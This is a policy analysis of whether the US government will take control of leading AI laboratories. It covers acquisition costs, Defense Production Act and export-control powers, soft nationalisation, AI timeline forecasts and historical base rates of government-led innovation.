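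Unlike the companies, the government could still pool the chips. The five companies' combined budget is 3.8 times that of Amazon, the largest spender. If computing power were divided like spending, a merger would still put the largest developer about a year ahead. But cloud companies rent out much of their capacity, so the government would have to take machines away from paying customers.

Private money may not keep flowing at this rate. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell by 70%, to about $62 billion. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried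 about AI spending. If investors stopped paying, the government might have to choose between rescuing the companies and letting them shrink. Schneier and Sanders want it to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic at that point. A crash would also make both companies much cheaper to buy.

### What buying a leading company would cost

Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, went public in November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17% (AP, 2026, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*). A 17% rise from $1.5 trillion gives a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports $1.3 trillion at the same share price. The two valuations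 probably count different sets of shares, perhaps because only one includes shares promised to staff.

| Sum | Amount | Years of spending at the Manhattan share | Years of spending at the NASA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | $828 billion | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| All of Anthropic, lower valuation | $1.3 trillion | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| All of Anthropic, higher valuation | $1.75 trillion | 14.3 | 7.2 |
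| 51% of Anthropic, higher valuation | $893 billion | 7.3 | 3.7 |

Buying even a bare majority of the shares would cost almost as much as the roughly $1 trillion the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. The actual price would probably be higher, because shareholders usually want a premium when someone bids for the whole company.

The government would also take on Anthropic's spending commitments. Ortutay reports that leases and other deals commit the company to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months. The first year's payments alone would use more than half of a budget set at the Manhattan share. Since Anthropic leases at least some of its computing power, the government could pay $1.75 trillion and still depend on other companies' datacentres. It would also own only one leading laboratory, while Aschenbrenner's merged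 project would need several. Google's laboratory is part of Alphabet, a far larger business than Anthropic.

These sums make an ordinary purchase hard to imagine, but a government has other ways to get control. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Sanders that would put half of every AI company's stock into a public fund. The newspaper opposes the bill and calls it a seizure. Half of Anthropic is worth about $875 billion at the higher valuation, and shareholders would bear that cost instead of taxpayers. Like any equity stake, the stock would not by itself create a government-led project. A contract or a legal order could give officials control of training without any purchase.

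High valuations may protect the companies from a government takeover more by making it politically risky than by making it expensive. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that a handful of technology companies make up an outsized part of the S&P 500 index, so a fall in their shares would hurt millions of Americans. A president who seized a leading laboratory would risk causing such a fall. The Army faced no similar risk in 1942, when DuPont took on plutonium production for a fee of one dollar.

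### Whether the government could act in time

Time may matter more than money. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its AI timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

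The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, while using employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the runs of the group's older model that match METR's estimate. That date deserves the least trust, because even the most aggressive version of the model had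 given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance.

Others think the group has gone too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines have shortened, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that governments or the laboratories could still slow progress. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that superintelligence must follow quickly. AI that excels at AI research may still lack data about other kinds of work, and METR's report contains no evidence about how long collecting that data would take.

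A superhuman AI researcher is not quite the same as AIR-10, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney define by how much it speeds up research teams. But if either arrived in 2027, the government would have only months to take control beforehand. Three years passed between Einstein's letter and Groves's appointment to run the bomb programme. At that speed, a government that first took notice in December 2026 would not put someone in charge until January 2030.

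The Army moved much faster once the decision was close. It set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and Roosevelt approved full-scale plants four and a half months later. At this pace, a government starting in January 2027 could have an organisation in place by mid-May, earlier than most of the dates in the November update. That is a generous assumption, though, because by August 1942 the country had been at war for eight months and committees had been studying the bomb for almost three years.

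How much time the government needs also depends on its goal. Building its own laboratory would take longest. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, but that 16 months is normally considered very fast. The government would also have to recruit researchers. Taking charge of a company that already has chips, staff and a half-trained model could be much quicker. Under enough pressure, a company could sign over control of its training and a copy of its model in an afternoon, and that would be enough to meet Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test.

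The case for private control might not hold in a crisis, because claims that the government cannot afford a project or move quickly enough describe how it behaves in normal times. During the Covid pandemic, the government invoked the Defense Production Act more than 100 times, and Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The same share today would be about $3 trillion, enough to buy Anthropic at its higher valuation with more than $1 trillion left over. In the 1940s, the Manhattan Project had a priority rating that put its orders for materials ahead of other buyers'.

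Even a government frightened by AI would need a plan before it could act. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND that urges the United States to prepare "break-glass" plans for AI crises. Without them, officials would be improvising with companies they barely understood, and mistakes would do serious damage. If Anthropic really is progressing at twice its historical rate, a takeover that stopped its work for three months would lose as much progress as the company used to make in six. Officials who feared China might therefore prefer to leave the company alone, while those who feared the AI itself might welcome the delay. But officials who wanted a delay might simply order a pause, which Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to begin, without starting a government project.

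The warning could also come too late. Another reader of Tabarrok's essay suggested that the first AI capable of alarming Washington might also be capable of doing AI research. If several companies had similar systems by then, seizing one would give the government a lead of perhaps a year. The reader thought a takeover more plausible if AI became good at many ordinary jobs well before it became good at research, because officials would then have years to gain control of the largest computing clusters. METR's findings make that order look less likely, since AI is already speeding up AI research.

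If Tadepalli is right, however, there could be a long gap between automated AI research and superintelligence, during which the government could step in. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's question would still resolve as "no", because a private company would have reached AIR-10 first. But Aschenbrenner could fairly claim to have been right, since he says that no start-up will be allowed to control superintelligence.

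## The case that government control will grow by degrees

The US government might get most of what it wants from AI companies without taking any of them over. Cheng and Katzke argue in *Soft Nationalization* that the government will respond to each new security worry with another legal or commercial measure of control, and will nationalise the laboratories only as a last resort. They call this gradual increase in control "soft nationalisation".

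Cheng and Katzke distinguish between owning an AI company and controlling what it does. Officials worry about specific dangers, such as hacking, new weapons and China getting hold of American models. They can deal with these while leaving the shareholders and executives in place and largely ignoring the company's ordinary products. Owning the company would add little and cost a great deal. Cheng and Katzke also expect policymakers to believe that a takeover would destroy the competition that gave the United States its lead. They doubt that the government could cleanly separate an AI laboratory from a company like Google, which has built its long-term plans around the lab.

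They list 13 sets of measures, each ranging from mild to severe. Oversight ranges from monitoring reports to officials stationed permanently inside the company, and control of compute ranges from a register of chips to government ownership of the largest clusters. Even in their most extreme scenario, set in 2035, the government buys outright a biotech start-up whose AI has made bioweapons easy to design, not one of the leading AI laboratories.

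The Cairo Review describes a similar process in stages. The government first uses reports and tests to learn what the laboratories are doing. It then requires its permission for some training runs and releases. After that, it draws the laboratories into classified work and gives them priority for chips and power. A takeover becomes a serious option only if all these steps fail or there is a crisis.

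### What each instrument can compel

The Defense Production Act is the broadest of the existing powers. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and three of its titles remain in force. Title I lets the government give orders to companies. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the routine use of this power from more doubtful ones. The government regularly requires companies to fill its orders first for products they already sell. The act also lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions of his choosing. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.

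Lawyers disagree about whether the act can force a company to supply something it does not make. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government in that dispute. A version of Claude retrained to remove its safety limits would look much more like a new product. The regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply, and the Supreme Court has become wary of finding vast powers in vague laws. Companies might raise the same objection to an order to hand over a model's weights, since the leading ones usually sell access to their best models, not copies of them.

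The act does not let the government conscript researchers either. Its text, published on govinfo, excludes employment contracts from the priority power. If the government ordered a laboratory to do a job, the people who knew how to do it could still resign.

The other two titles are less coercive. Title III lets the government lend, subsidise and buy to expand production. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the act's programmes in the 2027 fiscal year. That is a quarter of what the government would spend in a year if it matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, but the largest sums are for chemicals, critical materials and missiles. Title VII lets the government demand information, and President Biden used it for the reporting rules that his successor revoked. Title VII also allows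 companies to make voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law, which could help them form a consortium.

Most of these powers are temporary. A stopgap bill, whose text appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved their expiry from 30 September 2026 to 11 December. It became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In the first week of December, the act was days from lapsing unless Congress renewed it again. A House bill would renew it until 2031 but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That restriction is weaker than it looks, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

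Procurement terms bind only companies that want the government's business. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", but a supplier that objects can give up the contract and may lose little money by doing so. The American Security Project, a think tank, values the Anthropic contract at issue at $200 million, about 0.25% of what the company later raised by going public.

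A supply-chain designation raises the financial cost of refusal. It lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems as a security risk, and it can drive away other customers. But it cannot force a company to deliver a model. Lawfare reported that when the department designated Anthropic, it allowed six months in which the company would keep serving the military. Officials who ban a product they badly need do some harm to themselves, so the designation works better as a threat than as an actual ban.

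Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends technology abroad or shares it with foreign citizens inside the United States. This gives the department considerable power over laboratories with foreign researchers and customers in many countries. Officials cannot use the controls to start a training run or take a copy of a model, but they can make a release very difficult.

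This threat has made government evaluators more influential. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites companies to give officials access to powerful models for 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order sets up no licensing system. But *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the government can threaten immediate export controls. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks OpenAI had the government's use of export controls against Anthropic in mind when it agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

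Security clearances give officials a say over who works on a project, but a company needs them only for classified work. Officials cannot classify a company's own research, because the ordinary system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Some secrecy laws do apply to private research. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone creates it, but it does not cover AI in general. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suppress patent applications, but a laboratory can keep its methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them. To make frontier research secret, the government would probably need a new law, or contracts that put the research under its control.

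An equity stake can give the government votes, a board seat or a veto over certain decisions, depending on the terms of the shares. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the US government now holds stakes. In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, much of it grant money it had already promised the company. The same share of Anthropic would cost about $173 billion at the higher of its two reported valuations, and the government has no comparable sum in unpaid grants to exchange for it.

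Existing law therefore gives officials more ways to obstruct a company than to direct its research. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

### The limits on outright seizure

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because he feared that an imminent strike would disrupt the supply of weapons to Korea. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents that power when it rewrote labour law in 1947. In an opinion that courts still follow, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a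 president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will.

In 1952 the Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but the government told the Court that the procedure was too slow for the crisis. Congress let that part of the act lapse the following year. A president who seized an AI laboratory today would have less statutory support than Truman could have claimed. The president might describe the seizure as an allocation of "facilities" under Title I, but a court could well conclude that allocating a company's entire business was still a seizure.

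*Youngstown* restricts a president who acts alone. It would not stop Congress from passing a law to nationalise a laboratory, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners "just compensation". Courts normally measure this by market value, so taking all of Anthropic could cost as much as buying it, up to $1.75 trillion.

Lesser measures can also lead to a claim for compensation. Under the Penn Central test, a court looks at how much a regulation costs the owner, how far it upsets the expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an anonymous analysis, suggests that limits on compute or forced sharing of models could qualify if they made private AI development unviable. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property, and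 model weights look very much like trade secrets. But a company that had to give the Pentagon a copy of its weights would keep its own copy and its customers, so its loss, and therefore the compensation, might be small.

This difference is a good reason to expect officials to try partial measures first. Courts also have less to review when a company signs a contract under pressure than when soldiers occupy it. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth did not need to win a case under the Defense Production Act if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour.

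### A government-led project without a takeover

Most of the instruments provide neither of the two powers that Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test requires.

| Instrument | Control over when training starts and stops | A copy of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | None | No, only faster access to what the company sells |
| Allocation of compute | Can block a run, but cannot make a company begin one | No |
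| Procurement contract | Yes, if the company agrees to it | Yes, if the company agrees to it |
| Export controls | None | No |
| Clearances and secrecy | Indirect, through who may do the work | No |
| Supply-chain designation | None | No |
| Equity stake | Only if the shares carry control of that decision | Not by itself |
| Evaluators | None | No, only access for testing |

Suppose that in January the president decides that the next generation of models is vital to national defence. In February the Commerce Department uses the allocation power to reserve the country's largest computing clusters for defence work. Companies then need approval to train frontier models on those clusters, and officials can withdraw it at any time. The government in effect has the monopoly on compute that Hastings-Woodhouse described.

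In March the Defense Department offers a contract to one laboratory. The contract sets the date training begins, lets officials stop the run, and requires the laboratory to deliver the weights to a military datacentre for any lawful use. The laboratory signs because it cannot get enough chips any other way. Training ends in September. The government takes its copy, and the laboratory sells access to another copy with extra safeguards.

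This project is government-led from March, although nobody has bought a share or replaced an executive. The contract alone would meet both parts of the test, but without the allocation order the laboratory could have refused it. The allocation order alone would have let officials veto training, but not require a company to train anything for them. Newspapers might report the order as a dispute about chips and the contract as a large defence deal.

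The allocation order is the weak point. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Chips might well qualify. But the cloud companies would lose paying customers and probably sue, and a judge could suspend the order within days. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts a public-private partnership instead, because the government would want active and willing companies and the Defense Production Act mostly just gives government orders priority. A partnership could also meet the test if the contract contained the same terms.

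Government control could grow without making this combination likely. Suppose the government has a 60% chance of gaining control over training and a 60% chance of acquiring the finished models. If these are independent, the chance of both is 36%. If the same crisis would lead officials to demand both powers, the chance of both could be as high as 60%. If officials mostly treat one power as a substitute for the other, it could be as low as 20%.

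### An Apollo programme instead of a Manhattan Project

The government could also spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project without controlling the companies more tightly. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. The paper responds to the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024.

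Their programme has seven aims. It would spread AI through the economy, partly through advice centres for small businesses like those the government has long run for farmers. It would fund civilian uses such as health care and personal tutoring, research into methods that companies neglect, safety and security work, a national store of data, and new power stations, especially nuclear ones. The last aim is to avoid a dangerous escalation with China through diplomacy.

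Chessen and Martell think a secret military project would lose the public's trust. They compare AI to nuclear power, which the public still associates with the bomb even though, by their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They also doubt that secrecy would work, because knowledge of the main techniques has been spreading worldwide since 2017. A contest in building datacentres and power stations would favour China, which has been adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. They expect AGI to be useful in countless fields rather than a "wonder weapon", which would mean that the country that applies AI best gains more than the one that builds it first.

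None of the seven aims would let officials start or stop a company's training run, so the programme would not be a government-led project even if it spent the $100 billion a year that Chessen and Martell use for comparison. It would be compatible with soft nationalisation, since the government could fund tutoring software and impose export controls at the same time. The name may mislead people, because NASA directed the real Apollo programme and owned the spacecraft, and President Kennedy launched it to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Chessen and Martell borrow its openness and civilian leadership but give government a smaller part in the central task than NASA had. They also recommend the programme rather than predict it, and they concede that it might seem unrealistic while the administration was shrinking the federal government.

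### Whether anything could prove the theory wrong

Nearly every government action on AI since 2024 could count as soft nationalisation, including testing agreements, share purchases, threats and large contracts. Long periods of inaction are also consistent with the theory, because nobody has said how fast a gradual process should go. One early reader told Cheng and Katzke that the term hardly applied to ordinary contracts and some kinds of oversight, and they agreed that it did not suit many of the individual measures on their list. If routine regulation counts, the theory predicts only that the government will treat AI somewhat like banking or medicine.

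Evidence supports a theory only if it would be less likely under the alternatives. Suppose voluntary testing agreements were 90% likely if control is growing by degrees, 80% likely if a Manhattan Project is coming, and 60% likely if companies will stay firmly in charge. Seeing the agreements would then raise the odds of gradual control by a factor of 1.5 relative to lasting company control, but by only about 1.1 relative to a Manhattan Project. Binding government approval for each training run would be much stronger evidence against company control, but it would still do little to distinguish gradual control from the early months of a national project. Barnett and Scher, for example, describe an effort that begins by protecting the American lead and later becomes a full national project.

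Cheng and Katzke do make some claims that events could contradict. They wrote in 2024 that the process of increasing control "will only escalate" as AI improves. The revocation of Biden's reporting rules in January 2025 counts against this, although control was increasing again by mid-2026. They also predicted that the United States would not choose to slow frontier development without an international agreement that included rivals such as China. A federal pause on training without such an agreement would prove them wrong. The restrictions of 2026 applied to the release of models and not to training, so this prediction has held so far.

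The Cairo Review's stages are less accurate as a strict sequence. By early 2026, Anthropic had brought Claude into classified systems, but the government had no general rule requiring developers to report their safety tests. Part of the last stage therefore came before the first was complete. The article suggests that the government may extend its control more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. That account is more realistic, but it makes the next step harder to predict.

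The prediction that government control will grow by degrees needs a date and a list of powers to be clearly testable. For example, someone might predict that by the end of 2028 the government will have binding authority over the release of frontier models and a right to inspect training runs, while private investors still own most of every leading laboratory. This prediction would fail if officials still relied on voluntary agreements at that date, or if they had nationalised a leading laboratory.

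Without such terms, even nationalisation would not clearly refute Cheng and Katzke, because they allow for it as a last resort. A takeover would fit their account if officials had first spent a year trying contracts, export controls and clearances, and found that none worked. If the president had instead asked Congress for a takeover within weeks of the first serious scare, that would fit Aschenbrenner's account much better.

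## What past technologies show about government control

Aschenbrenner reasons from the atomic bomb and Tabarrok from electricity, and each picked an example that suits his case. A researcher can instead calculate a base rate from a list of past technologies that resemble AGI. After deciding what counts as government control, the researcher scores each technology 1 if the government controlled it, 0 if it did not, and a fraction if the government shared control with others. The base rate is the average score.

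### A count of 27.5 innovations

*Will the US government control the first AGI?*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses cases from 1886 to 2023 that Bill Anderson-Samways collected in 2023 for unpublished research. They include general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy; technologies that a serious scientific field deliberately set out to build; and dual-use technologies, which have both helpful and harmful applications. The study counts the government as being in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. An equal partnership with a company meets this definition, but regulation alone does not.

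Five of the scores show how the count works. The automobile (1886), the laser (1960) and the first synthetic bacterial genome (2010) each get 0. The first synthetic virus, a poliovirus (2002), gets 1. The electronic computer (1943) gets 0.33, because several groups developed it under different arrangements. These five add up to 1.33, which gives a base rate of 27%. The full list gives almost the same result: a total of 7.7 for 27.5 innovations, or 28%. (The number of innovations is not whole because at least one case carries partial weight.)

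The largest difference in the data is between war and peace. During the two world wars and the Cold War, the government controlled 5.37 of 15.5 innovations, or 35%. At other times it controlled 2.33 of 12, or 19%. Chance could easily produce a difference this size. Rounded to whole cases, the government controlled 7 of 27 innovations, including 5 of the 15 from wartime. If those 7 were distributed at random, at least 5 would date from wartime about 30% of the time.

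The author also admits that the split mostly compares one long period, from the First World War to the end of the Cold War, with all other years. Anything else unusual about that period might explain the difference. Gross and Sampat (2022) describe one candidate, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which started and managed the atomic research and dozens of other programmes during the Second World War. The government dissolved it after the war. If the high wartime rate depended on such an office, tension with China will not reproduce that rate by itself.

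To apply the split to AGI, the author imagined ten years of cold war between the United States and China, followed by a period in which 70% of years are peaceful. At the time, the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 56% chance that AGI would arrive within ten years. The estimate is therefore 56% of the wartime rate plus 44% of a mixed rate of 23.8%, or 30%. If the first decade is peaceful instead, the estimate is 20%. Many forecasters now expect AGI sooner. If it were certain to arrive within the decade, the estimates would be 35% with a cold war and 19% without one, so relations with China would matter more.

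Expensive projects were also more likely to be under government control. The author called a project expensive if its cost, as a share of GDP at the time, would equal more than $1 billion today. The government controlled 3 of the 8 expensive innovations (38%) and 4.7 of the 19.5 cheaper ones (24%). Changing one expensive project's score from 1 to 0 would lower the 38% to 25%, nearly closing the gap. Because AI is expensive to develop, the author suggests counting each expensive case three times, but this raises the overall rate only from 28% to 31%.

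When the author grouped the innovations in threes by date, government control peaked around 1945 but showed no clear decline over time. This gives little support to the common assumption that Washington used to lead innovation and no longer does, but with only about nine groups, a moderate decline would be hard to see.

The author also looked at research spending. A 2022 report by the Congressional Research Service put the American share of the world's research and development at 69% in 1960 and 31% in 2020. The 69% appears to come from a misread chart that covered only the G7 countries. The author compared seven large economies at each date and found a smaller fall, from 52% to 39%. These figures combine public and private money, so they are indirect evidence at best. The government's share of American research is more relevant, but the author did not investigate it. According to *Federally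 Supported Innovations*, the federal government funded 31% of the country's research and development in 2012, but 60% of its basic research.

### Five reference classes for AGI

Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney later compiled a dataset of 35 American innovations for the workshop reported in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. They applied the two-part test from their forecasting question to the innovations and sorted them into five reference classes.

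| Reference class | Government-led share | How the shared feature might matter |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | Large profits attract companies |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% | Uncertain rewards put companies off |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | Both companies and governments want them |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | 78% | The government can afford more than any one company |
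| Past AI systems | 23% | Companies that led before may keep leading |

Each class comes from a list that someone else drew up for another purpose, which limits the room for cherry-picking. Most of the ambitious technologies, for example, come from Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which used them to estimate how long AGI might take to develop. That report warns of selection bias, because its list leaves out many fields that failed. The bias is a serious problem for forecasting when AGI will arrive, but a smaller one here, because Anderson-Samways and Delaney assume that someone in the United States will build AIR-10 and ask who it will be.

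Four of the five shares are well above 28%, although the test is stricter. One reason is that Anderson-Samways and Delaney left out technologies that came wholly or partly from abroad. The study on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the automobile, which Karl Benz patented in Germany in 1886 and which Washington had no chance to control. Removing five such cases, each with a score of 0, would raise its base rate from 28% to 34%. The 28% therefore applies to the first AGI anywhere in the world, while the newer shares apply only to one that Americans build.

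The other main reason is the addition of megaprojects, most of which the government led. Anderson-Samways worked on both datasets, and the first three classes cover the same kinds of technology in each, so agreement between them would provide little independent confirmation.

### How the weights change the answer

To combine the five shares into one estimate, a forecaster has to decide how relevant each class is to AGI. Counting all five equally gives an average of 52%. Leaving out past AI raises the average to 59.5%, while giving it more weight lowers the estimate.

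| Weight on past AI (each other class has a weight of 1) | Past AI's share of the total weight | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 52% |
| 2 | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | 50% | 41% |
| 8 | 67% | 35% |

For example, with a weight of 4 on past AI, the other classes contribute 40 + 63 + 57 + 78 = 238 and past AI contributes 4 × 23 = 92. Dividing the total, 330, by the combined weight of 8 gives 41%. Giving past AI just over a quarter of the total weight is enough to put the probability of a government-led project below 50%. The correct weight is a matter of judgment, and reasonable people could choose any row of the table.

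Anderson-Samways and Delaney built an interactive tool for choosing weights. With equal weights, it gives 59% rather than 52% because it uses a linear regression instead of averaging the classes. The regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the probability that the government leads. The tool then adds up the effects for a technology with all five features, which AIR-10 arguably has.

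An average treats AIR-10 as if it belonged to one class picked at random, whereas the regression treats it as belonging to all of them. To use invented numbers, suppose a technology with none of the features has a 50% chance of being government-led. Being a megaproject adds 25 percentage points, being ambitious adds 10 and being dual-use adds 4, while being general-purpose subtracts 10 and being AI subtracts 20. The regression would then give AIR-10 a 59% chance.

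The regression also handles overlapping classes better than a simple average of the class shares. The atomic bomb, for example, was an ambitious project, a dual-use technology and a megaproject. If it appears in all three lists, the average counts it three times, each time in favour of government leadership. The regression counts it once and estimates how much each feature contributed, although a few dozen cases are too few to make those estimates reliable.

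The tool's 90% confidence interval is very wide, from 21% to 88%, because the tool has to estimate a starting level and five separate effects from only 35 cases. It also has to extrapolate, because probably none of the 35 innovations had all five features. On Berg and Ho's figures, 0.1% of GDP is about $30 billion today, while the chips used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $780 million, so probably no AI system in the historical data came close to being a megaproject. Eight of the eleven workshop participants raised their forecasts after seeing the reference classes, though mostly by small amounts.

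### Which classes resemble AGI most

The megaproject class has the highest share, at 78%, but its relevance is the most doubtful. It is included because the government can spend more than any single private actor. That was true of the bomb and the Moon landings, but Amazon alone plans capital spending in 2026 of about seven times the megaproject threshold. *Tip of the Iceberg* (Aka, 2025) found that the big technology companies also invest more in research and development than the federal government does outside defence. If high costs led to government control mainly because nobody else could pay, the 78% is weak evidence about AGI. The equally weighted average of the other classes is 46%.

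The low share for past AI might also be misleading, even though past AI looks like the closest match. The class consists of American models that Epoch AI considers historically significant and that have more than 1,000 citations. Most gave officials little reason to take charge. An image-recognition program, for example, did not threaten the balance of power. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, the government's lack of interest in earlier AI is weak evidence about how it will treat AGI.

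The past-AI share would also be higher if federal money counted as control. According to the Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation*, deep learning and reinforcement learning, the techniques behind today's leading models, came out of federally funded academic laboratories. But funding a professor's research does not give officials the power to stop it or keep the result. A base rate for federal funding would support predicting that public money will help somebody build AGI, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a government project.

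### Disputes over individual cases

One reader of *Will the US government control the first AGI?* objected to the score of 0 for the aeroplane. During the Second World War, Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were all building aircraft for the government. The author replied that Anderson-Samways had treated the Wright brothers as the inventors, and that they had no government affiliation. The reader answered that AI would then already count as private, because the researchers who invented neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s had little government involvement. (In fact, the Navy paid for one of the most famous early networks, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron.)

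The disagreement is about which stage of a technology's development corresponds to AGI. The Wrights flew in 1903, the Army bought its first aeroplane in 1909, and aircraft began to decide battles only later. By Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test, the Wrights' aeroplane was private, but a fighter that the Pentagon orders from Lockheed Martin can be government-led. The aeroplane should score 0 if AGI resembles a first flight, but probably 1 if AGI resembles the first aircraft that could win a war. The author accepts that the dataset does not treat stages consistently, and argues that nobody knows whether the crucial step to AGI will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods.

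The human genome is harder to score. The same reader pointed out that the US government had started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project, yet the dataset gives the decoding of the genome a 0. But at least 20 institutions in several countries took part, and from 1998 a private company, Celera, competed with them. Neither a 0 nor a 1 accurately describes the US government's large but partial role in decoding the genome. Anderson-Samways and Delaney avoided the problem in the later dataset by excluding the project as not purely American.

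Some doubtful scores err in the other direction. The synthetic poliovirus gets a full 1, but a team at a state university in New York made it, with Pentagon funding. ENIAC, an early computer that academics at the University of Pennsylvania built under a military contract, gets only 0.33. It is not obvious why the virus scores three times as high when both were university projects with military funding.

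| Change to the scores | Overall base rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Poliovirus from 1 to 0 | 24% |
| Human genome from 0 to 1 | 32% |
| Human genome and aeroplane from 0 to 1 | 35% |

These changes are modest because each affects only one or two cases out of 27.5, but they matter more within subgroups. Changing the poliovirus score to 0 would reduce the peacetime rate from 19% to 11%. The newer dataset divides 35 innovations among five classes, so each class has about seven, or somewhat more because the classes overlap. In a class of seven, one changed score moves the share by 14 percentage points.

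Missing cases could also affect the overall rate. The older dataset leaves out the gene-editing method CRISPR, which came from academic laboratories, and the F-35 fighter, a government project. The author attributes these gaps to how Anderson-Samways collected cases. Adding one case of each kind would raise the rate only to about 29%, but nobody knows what a complete list would contain. Even if every score were correct and the cases were a random sample of comparable technologies, a count of 7.7 out of 27.5 would be compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 47%.

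### What the counts imply about inevitability

The record is hard to reconcile with the claim that government control of AGI is inevitable. Every reference class includes important technologies that the government did not lead. Even among the megaprojects, they make up more than a fifth. Someone who puts the chance of a government AGI project near 100% therefore has to explain why AGI differs from most of these technologies.

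Aschenbrenner's explanation is that AGI belongs with decisive weapons. But that class contains very few cases, perhaps only the atomic bomb. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. With one government-led project out of one, it gives a probability of 2 in 3 that the next will also be government-led. Reaching 95% would take 18 government-led projects in a row. History offers too few examples to justify treating AGI like the bomb, so the case has to rest on arguments about what AGI can do.

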